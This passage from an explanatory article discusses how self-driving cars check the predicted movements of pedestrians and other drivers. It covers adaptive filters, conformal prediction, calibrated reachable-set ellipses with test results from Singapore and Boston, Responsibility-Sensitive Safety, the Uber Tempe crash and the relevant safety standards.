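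Tian and colleagues also ran both filters on 200 recorded encounters between human drivers. The adaptive filter flagged fewer as unsafe than the worst-case filter did, but the drivers still broke its limits. They even broke the limits of a filter that was given the range of each driver's next actions in advance. People evidently accept situations in which the other driver could cause an unavoidable crash, because they trust that driver not to cause one.

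These results assume perfect sensing, only two cars and a two-second horizon. The filter also needs some sign that a driver is not following the model. A distracted driver who holds a steady course through a roundabout shows this early, but a driver who cooperates until the last moment and then swerves does not.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the limits from a predictor's past errors. In the common "split" version, engineers run a trained predictor on recordings it has not trained on and note the error $s_i$ in each of $n$ cases. To cover a share $1-\alpha$ of future cases, they sort the errors and take

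$$q = \text{the } \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil\text{-th smallest of } s_1, \ldots, s_n$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The car then treats everything within $q$ of the predicted position as a place where the person might be.

With 99 recorded cases and a target of 95 per cent, $q$ is the 95th smallest error, perhaps 1.8 metres. If the next case is of the same kind as the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the 95 smallest is 95 per cent, so

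$$\Pr(s_{n+1} \le q) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

This holds for any predictor, however poor, and for any distribution of errors. A bad predictor simply gets larger regions.

A guarantee that holds at each time step may also be too weak for a planner that needs whole trajectories covered. If the regions at six time steps each cover 95 per cent of positions, up to 30 per cent of trajectories could fall outside at least one of them. *Transformer-Enhanced Data-Driven Output Reachability with Conformal Coverage Guarantees* (2026) covers whole trajectories by using the largest error at any step as the score.

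The argument requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the recorded cases and the new one would not change their joint probability. Driving can break this condition. The car may enter a city unlike the one in the recordings, and successive moments of a drive resemble one another more than moments from different drives do. The filter may also change how people behave, which is the feedback that concerns Bajcsy and Fisac. If the filter makes the car brake more often, pedestrians may step out more readily, and the recorded errors would no longer describe the new situation.

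Engineers can correct for a known shift by giving some recorded cases more weight. But *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) notes that this requires knowing the likelihood ratios, meaning how much more or less common each kind of case is in the new setting. A company entering a new city does not know these ratios in advance.

Even without any shift, the guarantee holds only on average across all cases. Suppose 90 per cent of cases are vehicles and 10 per cent are pedestrians. Regions that contain every vehicle but only half of the pedestrians still cover 95 per cent of cases. Developers can calibrate separately for pedestrians, but not for every rare kind of behaviour, because they need enough examples of each. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out that a conformal region also doesn't have to resemble a reachable set. The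 conformal region could leave out the case of a child who runs into the car's path.

Conformal methods improve coverage in tests. *Multi-Agent Reachability Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2023) compared methods on nuScenes with a coverage target of 95 per cent. A method that adapts to its confidence but has no conformal calibration covered between 82 and 93 per cent of positions, depending on the time step, while a conformal one covered between 97 and 100 per cent. Coverage above the target means the regions were larger than necessary, which makes a car more cautious.

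A single region around one predicted path wastes space when a driver may go straight or turn. In a simulation with three equally likely manoeuvres, *Multi-Modal Conformal Prediction Regions with Simple Structures by Optimizing Convex Shape Templates* (2023) fitted simple shapes to the errors, which improved the area of the regions by 68.9 per cent while keeping the target coverage of 90 per cent. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) also gives each mode its own region. With a 90 per cent target, its regions covered an average of 90.9 per cent of cases on a pedestrian dataset left out of training, and 99.8 per cent on nuScenes scenes at unfamiliar speeds. Coverage can therefore hold when test conditions differ from those in training, although the theory does not guarantee this.

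### Turning a predictor into a reachable set

Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation of Motion Plans Using Trajectory Predictors*, combine conformal calibration with a confidence measure. They first prove that, under certain conditions, a road user's reachable set is the smallest region that will contain the road user with probability 1. A predictor that gave the true probabilities would therefore also give the reachable set.

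Real predictors output several modes, each a bell-shaped distribution that never quite falls to zero, so a region containing all the probability would be infinite. Chakraborty and colleagues instead require a chosen share $\tau$, such as 95 per cent, and draw an ellipse around each mode. They choose the sizes $c_i$ of the ellipses to minimise their total area, subject to

$$\sum_{i} p_i \left(1 - e^{-c_i/2}\right) \ge \tau$$

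where $p_i$ is the probability of mode $i$ and the bracket is the share of that mode inside its ellipse.

This rule gives more space to likely modes. Suppose a driver goes with probability 0.9 and stops with probability 0.1, and both modes are equally spread out. For $\tau = 0.95$, the best ellipses contain 97.2 per cent of the first mode and 75 per cent of the second. If the predictor lowers the probability of stopping to 0.02, the best solution gives that mode no ellipse. An overconfident prediction like the one Zoox blamed for its crash could therefore remove the dangerous outcome from the check.

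Calibration partly corrects this. Using 35,220 recorded examples, the team enlarged the ellipses until they contained the recorded positions often enough. The ellipses for the sixth time step had to be about 7.3 times as wide with one mode and about 5.6 times as wide with five. The uncalibrated predictor was therefore badly overconfident. Having several modes helped because one of them was often closer to what happened.

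The system also compares earlier predictions with what each road user actually did. If its confidence falls, it enlarges the ellipses further, and one version switches to worst-case limits.

Chakraborty and colleagues trained the predictor AutoBot on nuScenes recordings from Singapore and tested the checks there and in Boston. The recordings contain no crashes, so the team created unsafe plans by changing the ego vehicle's path so that it met another road user. A false alarm is a safe case that the check flags as unsafe.

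| Check | Coverage, Singapore | False alarms, Singapore | Unsafe plans missed, Singapore | False alarms, Boston | Unsafe plans missed, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor's own 99% region | 54.8% | 1.2% | 33.3% | 1.2% | 51.9% |
| Calibrated ellipses | 90.0% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 5.2% | 13.0% |
| Calibrated, enlarged when confidence falls | 93.9% | 15.6% | 0% | 9.2% | 7.4% |
| Calibrated, worst-case limits when confidence falls | 96.0% | 24.4% | 0% | 21.2% | 0% |
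| Worst-case limits always | 99.5% | 43.7% | 0% | 45.4% | 0% |

The uncalibrated predictor missed a third of the unsafe plans in the city where it was trained and half in Boston, which was new to it. Calibration removed most of those misses but was less effective in Boston, as expected when exchangeability fails. Switching to worst-case limits only when confidence fell caught every unsafe plan in both cities, with about half as many false alarms as using those limits all the time.

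Coverage of the calibrated ellipses fell short of the 95 per cent target even in Singapore, possibly because the team calibrated each time step separately but measured coverage over whole trajectories. The percentages of missed plans would also fit test sets of only 33 unsafe cases in Singapore and 54 in Boston. If so, zero misses is weak evidence. The artificial plans also do not show how the checks would handle an unusual person, because the other road user always moved as in the recording.

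The false alarms are too frequent for a car that brakes at every warning. At two checks a second, a rate of 8.6 per cent means a false alarm about every six seconds on average, although they probably come in clusters. The experiment used recorded and altered plans, and its warnings never changed how a car drove. It also checked each road user separately, so it did not account for how people's movements depend on one another.

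### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Some engineers prefer to set limits with rules rather than a predictor. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed the best-known version, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS calculates safe distances from parameters such as reaction times and braking rates, much as in the following-distance example. When a distance becomes too short, the car must respond in a prescribed way.

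Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that driving data alone cannot prove a car safe. They want at most one death per billion hours of driving, and estimate that demonstrating this would take about 30 billion miles. Changing a single line of the planning software would mean driving those miles again. They say simulation does not solve the problem, because a new version of the software may confuse people in ways the simulator does not reproduce.

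They therefore want rules that others can check. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) independently used a computer theorem prover to show that RSS prevents collisions along the direction of travel. It also turned the proven model into code, so the proof also applied to the program. The proof does not show that the parameters are right or that a car's sensors measure distances correctly.

These checks can fail when people break the assumptions behind them. A driver may brake harder than the chosen parameter allows, or a pedestrian may run out where the rules expect nobody. *Vision Zero* (2019), a later defence of RSS, claims that crashes caused by driving decisions would become rare if all road users fully complied with its rules, but human drivers will not fully comply.

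Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that no car can guarantee zero crashes, because a car boxed in by others cannot avoid a crash if one of them steers into it. They aim instead for a car that never causes a crash and is careful enough to compensate for other people's "reasonable" mistakes. This standard follows the legal duty of care. They want developers and regulators to set its parameters together.

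The reply is more convincing about blame than about injuries. A pedestrian who makes an unreasonable mistake still gets hurt, and a learned predictor might have predicted the mistake from the way she was running. RSS also leaves the hardest question, what counts as reasonable, to whoever chooses its parameters.

A rule that bounds behaviour is safer than one that assumes a single path. Suppose Uber's software in the Tempe crash had assumed that any object near the road could move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, instead of relying on a goal for the object's class. When Elaine Herzberg entered the left through lane, 3.9 seconds before impact, she could have reached the car's lane in about two seconds at that speed. The check would have flagged her as a danger while the car still had time to stop, however the software had classified her.

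But a car that applied that rule to everybody would be almost useless in a city. A pedestrian standing a metre from the lane could be in it within half a second. At 10 metres per second, a car with the reaction time and brakes from the earlier example needs 13 metres to stop, so it would have to drive very slowly past anyone standing near the kerb. To drive at a normal speed, the car has to assume that most people on the pavement will stay there, and it needs some kind of prediction to tell which of them might step into the road.

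Checks on people's movements also do not make a car obey instructions, such as a row of cones closing a freeway lane.

### Checks in deployed cars and what standards ask

Little public information is available about the checks in driverless cars. Waymo's description of its onboard checking layer does not make clear whether it uses reachable sets, fixed rules or a second learned model, or what it assumes about people. Automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars, such as the Volvo system that Uber disabled in its test cars, is a simpler check. The evidence for the adaptive filter and the calibrated reachable sets comes from simulations and recordings, not from cars on the road.

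The main standard for car electronics, ISO 26262, covers hardware failures and software bugs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car can meet the standard and still crash because its software, while working as designed, makes a bad decision. In 2017 they could find no standard for safe driving decisions.

Later standards address that gap. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when an algorithm cannot handle a situation. UL 4600 calls for the developer of an autonomous vehicle to provide a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. IEEE 2846 covers the assumptions about other road users in safety models, such as how hard a vehicle ahead may brake.

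For a learned predictor, these standards call for documented assumptions, an analysis of what happens when those assumptions fail, and evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. They do not set a maximum prediction error or a minimum coverage. IEEE 2846 does not fix the values of its assumptions, so a developer has to justify the braking rate it assumes for the car in front, whether that is 3, 6 or 8 metres per second squared.
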